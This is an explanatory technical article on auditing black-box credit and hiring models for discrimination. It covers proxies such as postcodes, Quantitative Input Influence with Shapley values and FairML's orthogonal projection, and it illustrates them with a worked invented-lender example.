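# Auditing Black-Box Predictive Models for Discrimination: Input Influence, Feature Projection and Surrogate Models

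## What an auditor can ask of a hidden model

Banks, insurers, courts and welfare offices use predictive models to decide how to treat people. A predictive model takes recorded facts about a person, such as income or past debts, and returns a score, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan. Auditing a model for discrimination means finding out whether people fare worse under it because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids or restricts discrimination. The auditor may work for a regulator, a newspaper, a university or the company itself. Outsiders can rarely inspect the calculation because companies guard it as a trade secret, and a large model may be too complicated for even people with access to understand.

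In *FairML*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Adebayo (2016) imagined an analyst at a US consumer regulator who receives complaints about a bank. Rejected applicants believe the bank turned them down because of their race or sex. The bank chooses its borrowers with a neural network of one million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the analyst has no expertise in neural networks. Checking whether race is among the network's inputs is not enough, as the history of American mortgage lending shows.

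### Redlining and proxies

Redlining means refusing people credit because of where they live, even when they personally qualify for a loan. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, the Federal Housing Administration, which insured American mortgages, practised it from the start of its operations in 1934. Its staff held that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, since property values might fall before the borrower repaid the loan. The agency's 1938 manual recommended covenants restricting who could live in a house based on race. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining.

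The agency wrote race into its rules openly. A lender today can produce much the same pattern of refusals without recording anyone's race, if it uses postcodes and people of different races live in different places. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) starts from this case. The postcode acts as a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute, so that information remains even if the lender deletes race from the application form. Adler and colleagues point out that deleting the postcode as well is a crude remedy, because a postcode may also carry information unrelated to race, and other inputs may be partial proxies too.

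Inputs other than geography can also act as proxies. Until September 2017 the student lender Earnest scored applicants for refinancing partly on the default rate of the institution they had attended, which the US Department of Education publishes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle these and other claims, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

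The case is hard because a school's default rate is clearly connected with repayment. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls the traces of a protected attribute in other data "redundant encodings" and notes that accurate predictions will often rely on inputs that correlate with the attribute in some way. He sees no obvious way to decide how strong the correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant an input must be to justify its use despite the correlation. An auditor who objected to every correlated input would reject income as well as the postcode.

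### Three questions about one lender

A complaint of discrimination may contain three separate claims: that the model uses race, that information about race reaches the score through other inputs, and that racial groups receive different results. Any of these can be true while another is false, so each needs its own measurement.

Direct influence is the amount by which the output changes when the auditor changes one input and leaves the others unchanged. An auditor can use it to test the claim that the model uses race. Indirect influence is the extent to which information about an attribute affects the output through other inputs. Disparity is the difference between two groups in average score or rate of favourable decisions, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing what the inputs are.

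Direct and indirect influence are easy to confuse. Indirect influence measures how much a model's predictions depend on the information in a column, even if the model gets that information from another column. Friedler's *Interpreting and Auditing Machine-Learning Algorithms* illustrates the difference with a toy case. Each item in a list has a number, and a second column contains twice that number. A decision tree, which is a model built from yes-or-no questions, sorts the items into two types by checking only whether the plain number is in the first half of the list. When the auditor replaces the plain number with random noise, the tree's accuracy drops by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. Adding noise to the doubled number has no effect because the tree doesn't use that column, so its direct influence is zero. Its indirect influence is still 0.5, because removing all information about the doubled number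 requires the auditor to obscure the plain number too, which causes the same drop in accuracy.

American lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats an applicant differently because of a protected attribute. It requires no proof of prejudice or conscious intent beyond the difference in treatment itself. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral policy equally to everyone but the policy disproportionately burdens a protected group. The lender can defend such a policy as a business necessity, but the defence may fail if another policy would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

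These definitions follow the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), a handbook that the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA wrote for bank examiners. Its example of disparate impact is a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000, which excludes many minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule is being challenged in court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

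Direct influence is relevant to disparate treatment, and a disparate-impact case begins with a disparity. Indirect influence does not fit neatly into either category. The examiners' handbook classifies redlining as disparate treatment, since the lender acts because of the race of an area's residents. But if a training procedure gave weight to the postcode only because it predicted default in old records, perhaps nobody at the lender acted because of race, yet information about race still shapes the scores. An audit of indirect influence can show how a disparity arises, but it does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

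### The paired test

The analyst in Adebayo's scenario would get the best evidence by sending the bank applications that differ only in race or sex and comparing the number of loans each group receives. Adebayo calls this experiment the gold standard. It is a paired test, in which an auditor submits two cases that differ only in a protected attribute, or in a signal of it such as a name, and compares the results.

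Social scientists developed the design to study human decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names, as Cen and Alur recount in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. Because the researchers assigned the names, differences in schooling or experience cannot explain the gap. Cen and Alur add that such tests work better on software than on people. An auditor can cheaply test a model on thousands of cases, whereas recruiters who know they are being watched may behave differently.

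Even so, auditors often cannot run the experiment. Adebayo notes that it can be difficult and costly, that mistakes in design or execution can spoil it, and that it is impossible in some settings. A bank that verifies identities and pulls credit files will not process invented applicants.

Paired testing also has a problem of principle that a larger budget would not solve. The two applications are supposed to be identical apart from race, and someone has to decide what "identical" covers. If both applicants live in the same street, the test picks up direct influence but misses redlining altogether. Giving each applicant an address in a neighbourhood typical of their own group makes the test pick up the effect of the neighbourhood, including any part of it unrelated to race. Most methods for auditing hidden models try to approximate a paired test by altering data instead of sending in applicants,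 and much of the disagreement over them is about what should change along with the protected attribute.

### An example lender

A small invented lender makes this disagreement measurable. Every applicant belongs to one of two groups of equal size, and A records the group as +1 or −1. The lender also holds a neighbourhood score N and an income I, both on standardised scales on which zero is the average. They arise as follows:

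- N = 0.8A + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36
- I = 0.3A + independent noise, where the noise has variance 0.91
- Score = 2N + I

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A has variance 1, so N has variance 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and I has variance 0.3² + 0.91 = 1. The covariance of N and I, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, all of it due to their common link with A. The model receives A from the application form, but its scoring formula gives A no weight.

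An applicant from group +1 with N = 0.5 and I = −0.2 scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Changing A to −1 while keeping N and I fixed leaves the score at 0.8. The same holds for every other applicant, so the direct influence of A is zero. The group averages, however, are very different.

| | Group A = +1 | Group A = −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average N | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average I | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
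| Average score (2N + I) | +1.9 | −1.9 | 3.8 |

The neighbourhood score contributes 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 of the 3.8 disparity, and income contributes the other 0.6. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the lender approves every score above zero, it approves about 89 percent of one group and 11 percent of the other. N is a strong proxy for group and I is a weak one. With normal noise, guessing each applicant's group from the sign of N alone would be right about 91 percent of the time.

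The two versions of the paired test now give different results, both correctly calculated. A twin with the same N and I gets the same score. If the twin is from group −1 and its neighbourhood and income are shifted by the usual difference between the groups, N is 1.6 lower and I is 0.6 lower, so the score is 3.8 points lower.

A model can also depend directly on A and show no gap between group averages. Suppose a second lender noticed the disparity in the original lender's scores and changed the formula to 2N + I − 1.9A. Both groups would then average zero, but flipping A would move every applicant's score by 3.8 points. An auditor who compared only group averages would clear this lender, while one who ran only the paired test, with N and I fixed, would miss the original lender's disparity.

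The example deliberately omits any record of who repaid, which matters in law. Without that record, an auditor cannot tell whether the weight on N is a business necessity or a relic of segregation, either from the figures or by testing the formula.

### What each kind of access allows

Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, and nothing more. If an auditor knew that the example lender's formula was a weighted sum, four queries would reveal the weights: one with every input at zero, and one for each input set to 1 while the others stay at zero. The weights are 0 for A, 2 for N and 1 for I. Real models are nonlinear and their inputs interact, so they take many more queries. To measure the disparity, the auditor also needs a realistic set of applicants from both groups. For their 2016 audit of PredPol, a policing model, Lum and Isaac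 had police records and a synthetic population to use as inputs, according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025).

Often the auditor gets only a fixed table of past cases with their inputs and scores. Koulish and Evans obtained labelled records of this kind through court orders when they studied the risk classification tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as Zaccour and colleagues also describe. If the table records each person's group, the auditor can compute the disparity of 3.8 by subtraction. The auditor cannot flip A, because each applicant appears with only one value of A. The auditor can instead fit a formula to the table, but this formula only imitates the model, and it can change depending on what the table leaves out. Suppose the example lender hands over scores, groups and incomes but withholds N. The best-fitting formula is then 1.6A + I. The lender appears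 to add 1.6 points for members of one group and subtract 1.6 for members of the other, although it gives A no weight.

An auditor who has the model file can learn the most about how the model works, because they can run it privately as often as needed and examine the intermediate steps. For the example lender, they could read the weights 0, 2 and 1. But the file contains no applicant data, and the auditor still needs to know who applies to measure the disparity. If the two groups lived in equally rated neighbourhoods, the same formula would produce a disparity of 0.6 instead of 3.8. *White-box access* usually means more than having the file. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it to include the training data and the process that produced the model, and uses "grey-box" only for access to a deployed system's logs and settings without its weights.

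Zaccour and colleagues also count a fixed table of inputs and outputs as black-box access, and found that auditors of public-sector algorithms most commonly work from a sample of this kind. Cen and Alur's narrower definition is more useful for comparing methods, because it requires that auditors can choose the inputs and so run experiments, which a fixed table doesn't allow.

An auditor can sometimes gain more by negotiating for more queries than for deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups, then trained other networks to estimate those gaps from 4 to 100 queries. Giving the estimating network access to the classifier's inner layers as well as its predictions cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where the largest possible gap is 1. Increasing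 the number of queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the estimating network was reasonably large. This is because a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. The classifiers had five inputs and used synthetic data, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank's model, but the reasoning should.

In the same study, however, an auditor who saw only predictions did no better than chance at detecting when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, no matter how many queries the auditor made. According to Cen and Alur, black-box audits also cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

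### The first general methods

Auditors had long compared group averages and run paired tests. Methods for tracing influence through an arbitrary hidden model appeared within about two years of each other. Adler and colleagues trace the modern work to Breiman's random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. In 2014 Henelius and colleagues randomly shuffled sets of inputs and checked how consistent a model's predictions remained. They wanted to understand classifiers in general, and Adler and colleagues later showed that their technique could not detect proxies.

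In 2015 Feldman, Friedler and colleagues tested the data by trying to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs. If nobody can predict it, Friedler argues, then information about the attribute cannot influence any model that uses those inputs. The example lender's data fail this test badly because N reveals so much about A. But the test concerns what a model could do with the data, so it would give the same result for a lender that collected N and then ignored it.

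Three methods that examine the model itself followed in 2016. Datta, Sen and Zick replaced inputs with values drawn at random from the data. Adebayo's FairML removed from the other inputs any part that was a linear function of the attribute under test. Adler and colleagues shifted the values of each input until its distribution was the same in every group. For the example lender, scrambling A alone always yields zero, so what each method can find depends on what it does to N and I.

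## Quantitative Input Influence: replacing inputs at random

A moving company uses software to decide whom to hire. The software receives each applicant's sex, lifting ability, age, marital status and education, and it approves fewer women than men. In the company's data, men can lift more on average. The company may be able to defend the result as a business necessity if the software relies on lifting ability, but that defence would be much harder if it relied on sex. Hiring rates don't show which input the software relies on, because both correlate with the decisions.

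Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) gives the example of an analyst who finds that hiring software approves 20 percent of women. The analyst replaces each woman's sex with a randomly drawn value, runs the software again and gets the same approval rate. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20 percent. So the software uses lifting ability and ignores sex, no matter how closely the two are correlated in the data.

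Quantitative Input Influence (QII) turns this experiment into a general procedure:

1. Choose a quantity of interest, Q. This is a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the share of women it approves.
2. Replace one input, for each person, with a value drawn independently from the data. Leave the person's other inputs alone.
3. Run the model on the altered records, recompute Q and take the difference.

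Influence of input i on Q = Q(original data) − Q(data with input i replaced)

The auditor can carry out the second step by copying the value from a randomly chosen person. This keeps the overall mix of values in the column but breaks the column's link with the others. In the altered records, women can lift as much as men on average, and the applicants as a whole are about as strong as before.

The procedure requires black-box access and a realistic set of people as input. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) proposed an earlier measure, which counted how often two profiles that differed in a single feature received different outcomes. This worked for Google's advertising, where the researchers could create simulated users with any combination of sex, age and language. A table of real people may contain no pairs that differ in only one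 feature. Random replacement creates the missing profile and runs the model on it, although the profile may describe an impossible person, such as a husband who has never married.

### Individuals, groups and disparities

Write c(X) = 1 when the model approves a person with inputs X, and X′ for the same inputs after the auditor has replaced input i. Choosing different quantities of interest gives different measures of influence:

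- For an individual x: P(c(X) = 1, given X = x) − P(c(X′) = 1, given X = x)
- For a group Y: P(c(X) = 1, given X in Y) − P(c(X′) = 1, given X in Y)
- For a disparity: D(X) − D(X′), where D is the absolute difference between the approval rate in group Y and the rate among everyone else

An applicant with N = 0.5 and I = −0.2 has a score of 0.8, which is above the example lender's cut-off of zero. If the auditor replaces N with random draws, the lender approves the applicant about 47 percent of the time, so the influence of N on this approval is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.16 for income and 0 for A. For group −1, replacing N raises the approval rate from 11 to 45 percent. The influence of N is therefore negative, meaning that the lender's use of the neighbourhood score lowers the group's approval rate.

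Datta, Sen and Zick also measure an input's influence on one person's decision as the chance that replacing the input at random changes that decision, in either direction. The average of this chance over everyone measures how much the input matters to the model's decisions in general.

Quantitative Input Influence measures disparity as the difference between two groups' approval rates rather than their ratio. American employment practice often uses a ratio, under a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the other group's. Ratios become unstable when a model approves very few people. For example, approval rates of 1 and 2 percent give a ratio of 50 percent, well below the 80 percent threshold, although they differ by only one percentage point.

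The paper's discussion of its results reverses the sign that its definition gives to influence on disparity. All figures here follow the definition. A positive number means that the gap shrinks when the auditor randomises the input, so the model's use of that input widens the gap. A negative number means that the model's use of the input narrows the gap.

For the example lender, the natural quantity of interest is the difference in average score, which is 3.8. The auditor always sorts applicants by their original group, even after replacing A.

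| Input replaced | Average score, A = +1 | Average score, A = −1 | Disparity left | Influence on disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.9 | −1.9 | 3.8 | |
| A | +1.9 | −1.9 | 3.8 | 0 |
| N | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| I | +1.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

A randomly drawn N averages zero in both groups, so only the gap from income remains. These are the same contributions that were read from the formula in the first section, but an auditor can obtain them without seeing the formula. The same test on approvals splits the gap of 78 percentage points into 69 points from N and 9 from income.

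Random replacement is only one way to take an input out of use. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, lists others, such as deleting the value or giving everyone the average, and warns that they can lead to different results. For the example lender, giving every applicant the average N leaves an approval gap of about 25 percentage points, compared with 9 after random replacement. The gap is larger because income decides every case when N is constant, whereas a random N moves scores so much that income seldom decides the outcome.

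The absolute value in the definition of disparity can also mislead, because it hides the direction of the gap. The second lender in the first section, whose formula was 2N + I − 1.9A, had equal group averages because its weight on A offset the other two inputs. Replacing any one input opens a gap, so all three have a negative influence on disparity: −3.8 for A, −3.2 for N and −0.6 for I. An auditor might conclude that every input makes this lender fairer. If the sign of the gap is kept, the influences are 3.2 for N, 0.6 for I and −3.8 for A, which shows that A offsets the other two.

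### Inputs that matter only together

Many decisions don't change when an auditor replaces one input. Datta, Sen and Zick examined a model trained on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, every input had an influence of zero.

Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and well paid, so it refuses a young person on a low income. Changing only the person's age or only their income doesn't alter the decision, because the other condition is still unmet, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither input matters.

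The remedy is to replace several inputs at once, drawing the new values from one randomly chosen person so that they keep their natural relationship to each other. The influence of the set of inputs is the resulting change in Q. If half of all people are old, half are well paid, and age and pay are unrelated, replacing both inputs gives the refused applicant a one-in-four chance of approval.

To credit each input separately, an auditor can measure its marginal influence, which is the extra influence that comes from adding it to the set of inputs already being replaced. Income has no marginal influence when it is replaced alone, but it has a marginal influence of 1/4 when it is added after age. Marginal influence therefore depends on the order in which inputs are added, and a fair measure should not depend on an arbitrary order.

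### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Political scientists later used it to measure voting power, which can differ from the number of votes held. In American presidential elections, for example, swing states such as Pennsylvania can have more power over the result than their electoral votes suggest. Datta, Sen and Zick apply Shapley's method to a model's inputs, treating the inputs as the members and influence as the earnings.

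The Shapley value of an input is its average marginal influence over all orders in which the auditor could add the inputs. With n inputs and v(S) as the influence of set S, it is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(inputs before i, together with i) − v(inputs before i)]

For the young applicant on a low income, let v be the chance that the decision changes when inputs are replaced at random. In either order, the first input replaced adds nothing to v and the second adds 1/4, so age and income each receive an average of 1/8.

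For an old applicant on a low income, replacing income changes the refusal half the time, and replacing age never does. Replacing both changes it only a quarter of the time, because the applicant may lose the advantage of being old. The influence of income is therefore (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8, and that of age is (0 − 1/4)/2 = −1/8. The negative sign is correct because being old counted in the applicant's favour.

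Datta, Sen and Zick justify the Shapley value by the conditions it satisfies:

- **Symmetry**: two inputs that add the same influence to every set receive the same value.
- **Dummy**: an input that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- **Efficiency**: the values add up to the influence of replacing all inputs together.
- **Monotonicity**: if an input adds at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, its value is at least as high.

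Shapley's original proof used symmetry, dummy, efficiency and additivity. Additivity means that when two problems are added together, the values for the combined problem are the sums of the values for each. Datta, Sen and Zick find this hard to justify for influence, because it implies that multiplying Q by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant. The objection is weak, since their own definition of influence has the same property. They rely instead on Young's theorem that the Shapley value is the only measure satisfying symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity.

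Such conditions can conflict in other settings. Datta, Datta and colleagues proved that, for their 2015 measure, symmetry, dummy and additivity together force every feature's influence to zero. Their version of symmetry was stricter because it also required influence to stay the same when a feature's values are relabeled, for example by swapping "male" and "female" throughout.

The conditions also leave a choice of measure. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, gives every set equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of set. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total influence. The choice doesn't matter for the example lender, because its inputs contribute separately to the average score. Each input adds the same amount to the disparity in any order, so the Shapley values are again 0, 3.2 and 0.6.

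### Estimating influence by sampling

The income model's 13 inputs form 8,192 possible sets and can be arranged in more than six billion orders. Computing even one input's influence exactly requires pairing every person with every possible donor of a replacement value. Auditors therefore estimate the averages from random samples.

The Hoeffding bound gives the number of samples needed. For quantities between 0 and 1, an estimate from n samples will be within ε of the true value, except with probability at most δ, if n is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). An error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence requires about 18,400 samples, however large the dataset. Datta, Sen and Zick used 37,000. On an ordinary computer, they computed influence on disparity in about half a second for a logistic regression, a model that converts a weighted sum into a probability. Shapley values for one individual took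 about 7 seconds. They took 42 minutes for a support vector machine, a slower model that can draw curved boundaries between classes. An outside auditor would also need the company's permission to send that many queries.

Publishing the results can reveal information about people in the data, so the researchers also tested adding random noise to protect their privacy. The noise barely affected the figures for large groups but made those for small groups less accurate. The researchers considered a disparity figure no longer useful if the noise exceeded 0.005. For the two smallest racial groups in the Adult data, this happened in 8 percent of cases for the group of 311 people and 13 percent for the group of 271.

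### Withholding sex from the model

Companies often respond to concerns about discrimination by removing the protected attribute from the inputs. Datta, Sen and Zick tested this by training four kinds of model twice, once with sex as an input and once without. The table shows the results for predicting income, where influence is the average chance that replacing a person's sex changes the prediction.

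| Model | Influence of sex when supplied | Disparity with sex supplied | Disparity with sex withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.036 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Support vector machine | 0.044 | 0.377 | 0.312 |
| Decision tree | 0.023 | 0.302 | 0.377 |
| Random forest | 0.012 | 0.315 | 0.302 |

When sex is withheld, its influence is zero in every model by definition, because changing a value that a model never receives cannot change its output. Yet the disparity between men and women barely changes for logistic regression and rises for the decision tree, because other inputs carry enough information to reproduce it.

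The influence figures are low when the model receives sex as an input partly because a random draw often returns the sex a person already had. The influence is therefore lower than the share of decisions that would change if the auditor flipped everyone's sex. For inputs with only two values, QII is a conservative measure of direct use.

The researchers ran the same test on the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which follows Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Their models predicted whether someone had ever been arrested, as a stand-in for predictive policing. Withholding sex raised the disparity between men and women in two of the four models and lowered it in the other two, so an auditor cannot assume in advance which way withholding it will move the disparity.

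### Which inputs drive the gap

Measuring each input's influence on a disparity can identify the inputs responsible for it. For the income model, marital status had the greatest influence on the gap between men and women, at 0.09. Sex came next at 0.07, and no other input widened the gap by more than about 0.02. Marital status also had the most influence on predictions overall, ahead of occupation, family relationship and capital gains.

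Family relationship had an influence of −0.09 on the gap, so randomising it would widen the disparity. This is surprising because the column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal a married person's sex. An input can therefore be an excellent proxy and still narrow a disparity, depending on how the model uses it.

The same is true of race in the arrests data. Drug history had more influence on predictions than any other input and correlates with race, yet its influence on the racial disparity was −0.08, and that of smoking history was −0.05. Removing either input because of its correlation with race would have widened the gap.

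In the same model, race had an influence of only about 0.01 on the racial disparity, but an input with little influence on the overall gap can still strongly influence predictions for particular people. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a man they call Mr. Z, who was Black, born in 1984, and had no history of drug use or smoking. The model predicted that he had been arrested, and his Shapley values showed that race, birth year and sex contributed most to that prediction.

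Changing the quantity of interest can also reverse the conclusion about an input. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) studied the Adult data using only age, education, working hours and marital status. Among people who earned over $50,000, a model correctly identified men about 24 percentage points more often than women. Using Shapley values, they estimated that age widened this gap by about 21 points and working hours by 14, while marital status narrowed it by 15. Their models and way of removing inputs also differ from those of Datta, Sen and Zick, so the choice of quantity may not explain the whole reversal. Still, an auditor who reports that marital status "causes the gap" needs to specify which difference between groups was measured.

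### Discrimination planted by postcode

In real data nobody knows the true amount of discrimination, so Datta, Sen and Zick also added a known amount. They assigned each person a random postcode and marked a fraction of the postcodes as discriminatory. Every member of the protected group assigned one of these postcodes automatically received a negative decision.

As the researchers increased that fraction, the influence of sex on the income decisions rose almost in a straight line. The influence of marital status fell, because marital status could no longer affect the decisions for people whom the planted rule had already rejected. QII therefore tracked the amount of discrimination well.

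The experiment shows that QII can detect direct discrimination that happens only in certain places. It did not test redlining, because the researchers assigned postcodes at random and the planted rule used sex directly. A postcode therefore carried no information about sex, and the experiment gives no evidence about whether QII can detect an input that stands in for a missing protected attribute.

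### What counts as a discriminatory proxy

Datta, Sen and Zick argue that inputs with high influence on disparity are proxies and also cause the disparity. This is exactly right for the example lender, where the influence of each input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the group averages. An input has zero influence if its average is the same in both groups or if the lender ignores it. The data test in the first section could not detect that the lender ignores an input.

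When inputs interact, however, an input can have high influence on disparity without being a strong proxy by itself. Tschantz points out that the language a family speaks at home reveals much more about whether they are immigrants when the country they live in is also known. A model could disadvantage immigrants by using language and country together as a strong proxy, even if neither input reveals much by itself. Replacing either one would break the combination and reduce the disparity, so both would have high influence on it.

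The measure can also miss proxies. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that uses postcodes to favour white applicants. To hide this, the bank also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, so that offers overall no longer correlate with race. Replacing the postcode at random creates no disparity either, so the postcode's influence on disparity is zero. The paper's solution requires more than black-box access, because it involves searching the model's code for an intermediate calculation that both predicts race and affects the decision.

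*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extends this search to mixtures of inputs in models that are weighted sums. It measures a mixture's association with the protected attribute by their squared correlation, and the mixture's influence by its variance as a share of the score's variance. In the example lender, the term 2N has an association of 0.64 with A and an influence of 0.67. Adding part of the income term, to make 2N + 0.3I, raises these to 0.65 and 0.73, so the mixture is a slightly stronger proxy than the neighbourhood score alone. The measure also detects the proxy in the second lender, even though the group averages are equal. The influence of 2N there is 1.7, which is above 1 because the adjustment for A cancels much of the term's variation.

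Even a perfect measurement of an input's influence would not determine whether using the input is discriminatory. Datta, Sen and Zick call this a normative judgement that depends on the task. Their example is SAT scores, which American universities widely accepted in admissions although the scores may be proxies for several protected attributes. Some universities had stopped requiring them for that reason. QII could measure how much the scores affected admissions, but people who accepted that figure could still disagree about whether to use the scores.

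Tschantz gives a contrasting medical example. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but using it to predict sickle-cell anaemia hardly seems like racial discrimination, because the test is directly relevant to the disease. A lender might make a similar argument about income and repayment, which the influence figures of 3.2 and 0.6 can neither support nor refute.

The law has no agreed boundary either. Tschantz notes that in American employment law the business-necessity defence has grown to cover almost anything that furthers a business's goals. A model that predicts well may easily satisfy it. Some legal scholars would require an employer to show that its model does more than use certain inputs as stand-ins for race.

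Yeom and colleagues build such judgements into the audit. The auditor can exempt an input whose use has an accepted justification, then search for proxies that do not depend on it. In one of their two law-enforcement datasets, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest proxy overall, so most of the dispute about that model would be about a single input.

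## FairML: projecting features out of a bank's credit data

In the lender example, random replacement gave A an influence of zero because it left the neighbourhood score N and income I unchanged. To measure how much information about A reaches the lender's score, an auditor has to change N and I too. FairML, the toolbox in Adebayo's thesis, does this by orthogonal projection, which subtracts from every other input the part that is a linear function of the input under test.

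### Subtracting one input from the rest

Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, give this formula for removing input i from another input j:

x_j* = x_j − ((x_i · x_j) / (x_i · x_i)) × x_i

Each x is a column with one value per person. The dot product x_i · x_j multiplies each person's two values and adds up the results. The fraction is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts x_j from x_i, so x_j* is what remains of x_j after the auditor subtracts that prediction.

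In the example lender's data, every column averages zero, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance. Removing A turns N into N − 0.8A and I into I − 0.3A, which leaves only the noise. The applicant from group +1 with N = 0.5 and I = −0.2 now has N = −0.3 and I = −0.5, and the score falls from 0.8 to −1.1. Everyone in group +1 loses 1.9 points and everyone in group −1 gains 1.9, so the disparity of 3.8 disappears. The 1.9-point change is half the shift in the paired test with a typical twin from the other group, because projection moves both groups to the midpoint between them.

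To rank the inputs, the auditor repeats the following steps for each one:

1. Take the input out of the data and subtract its linear trace from all the others.
2. Run the model on the altered data.
3. Compare the model's performance with its performance on the original data. The size of the difference is the input's influence.
4. Restore the original data before testing the next input.

Performance here means either the share of correct classifications or the mean squared error. An auditor doesn't need to know who repaid if they measure error against the model's own original scores. The error then starts at zero, and an input's influence is the average squared change in the score.

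When the auditor removes N from the example lender's data and sets the empty column to zero, income becomes I − 0.24N. The score changes by 2N + 0.24N = 2.24N, and the average square of this change is 2.24² = 5.02. Removing A changes the score by 1.9A, with an average square of 3.61, and removing income changes it by 1.48I, with an average square of 2.19.

| Input removed | Set to zero, others unchanged | Projection, column set to zero | Projection, column shuffled |
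|---|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 5.02 | 9.02 |
| A | 0 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| I | 1 | 2.19 | 3.19 |

Projection moves A from last place to second, which is the result an auditor looking for redlining wants. The three influence figures add up to 10.82, although the variance of the whole score is only 5.96, because projection counts information that two inputs share under both of them. Income's influence, for example, more than doubles, from 1 to 2.19, because removing income also removes the part of N that income can predict. Unlike Shapley values, then, the figures don't divide a total among the inputs.

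### What goes into the empty column

Adebayo and Kagal's algorithm returns one column fewer than it receives, but a hidden model trained on three inputs still needs three, so the auditor has to fill the missing column. *Inclusive Machine Learning*, Pretto's walkthrough of the released package, lists three options: a constant, the column's median, or a random shuffle of its values. The package calls the first option "constant-zero", but Pretto describes it as a random constant. Filling the example lender's N with a constant c gives it an influence of 5.02 + 4c², so an auditor should check which constant the installed version uses.

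The choice can also decide whether the audit catches a lender that uses the protected attribute openly. The second lender from the first section uses the formula 2N + I − 1.9A. Projection removes 1.9A from the first two terms, and setting A to zero removes the −1.9A. These changes cancel exactly, so no score moves and A's influence is zero, even though flipping A with N and I fixed would move every score by 3.8 points. If the audit shuffles the column instead, the lender adjusts scores using other applicants' values of A, and A's influence is 3.61.

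To avoid this problem, an auditor can report two figures, one for changing A alone and one for removing A's traces from the other inputs. FairML merges these figures, which can have opposite signs.

Projection also produces records unlike any in the model's training data. A column that held 1 for married people and 0 for everyone else now contains fractions and negative numbers. A weighted sum treats these like any other values, but a decision tree that splits at 0.5 may send a person down an unexpected branch. Some of the measured change will then reflect how the model handles records that no real person could have. Random replacement can also create impossible combinations of values, but each value comes from a real person.

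### Why the columns need centring

The slope in Adebayo and Kagal's formula equals covariance divided by variance only if the column under test averages zero. Neither their paper nor Adebayo's thesis includes a step that ensures this. Real columns such as age or income rarely average zero unless they are centred, which means subtracting the column's average from every value.

Suppose the example lender codes the two groups as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, and uses a neighbourhood scale that is 5 points higher for everyone. Its formula becomes 2(N − 5) + I, so every applicant keeps the same score. The average N is now 5.8 in the group coded 1 and 4.2 in the group coded 0, so the gap is still +1.6. Only people coded 1 contribute to the dot products, so the slope is their average N, 5.8. The projection subtracts 5.8 from each of them and nothing from anyone else. Their average N drops to 0 while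 the other group's stays at 4.2, so the gap changes from +1.6 to −4.2.

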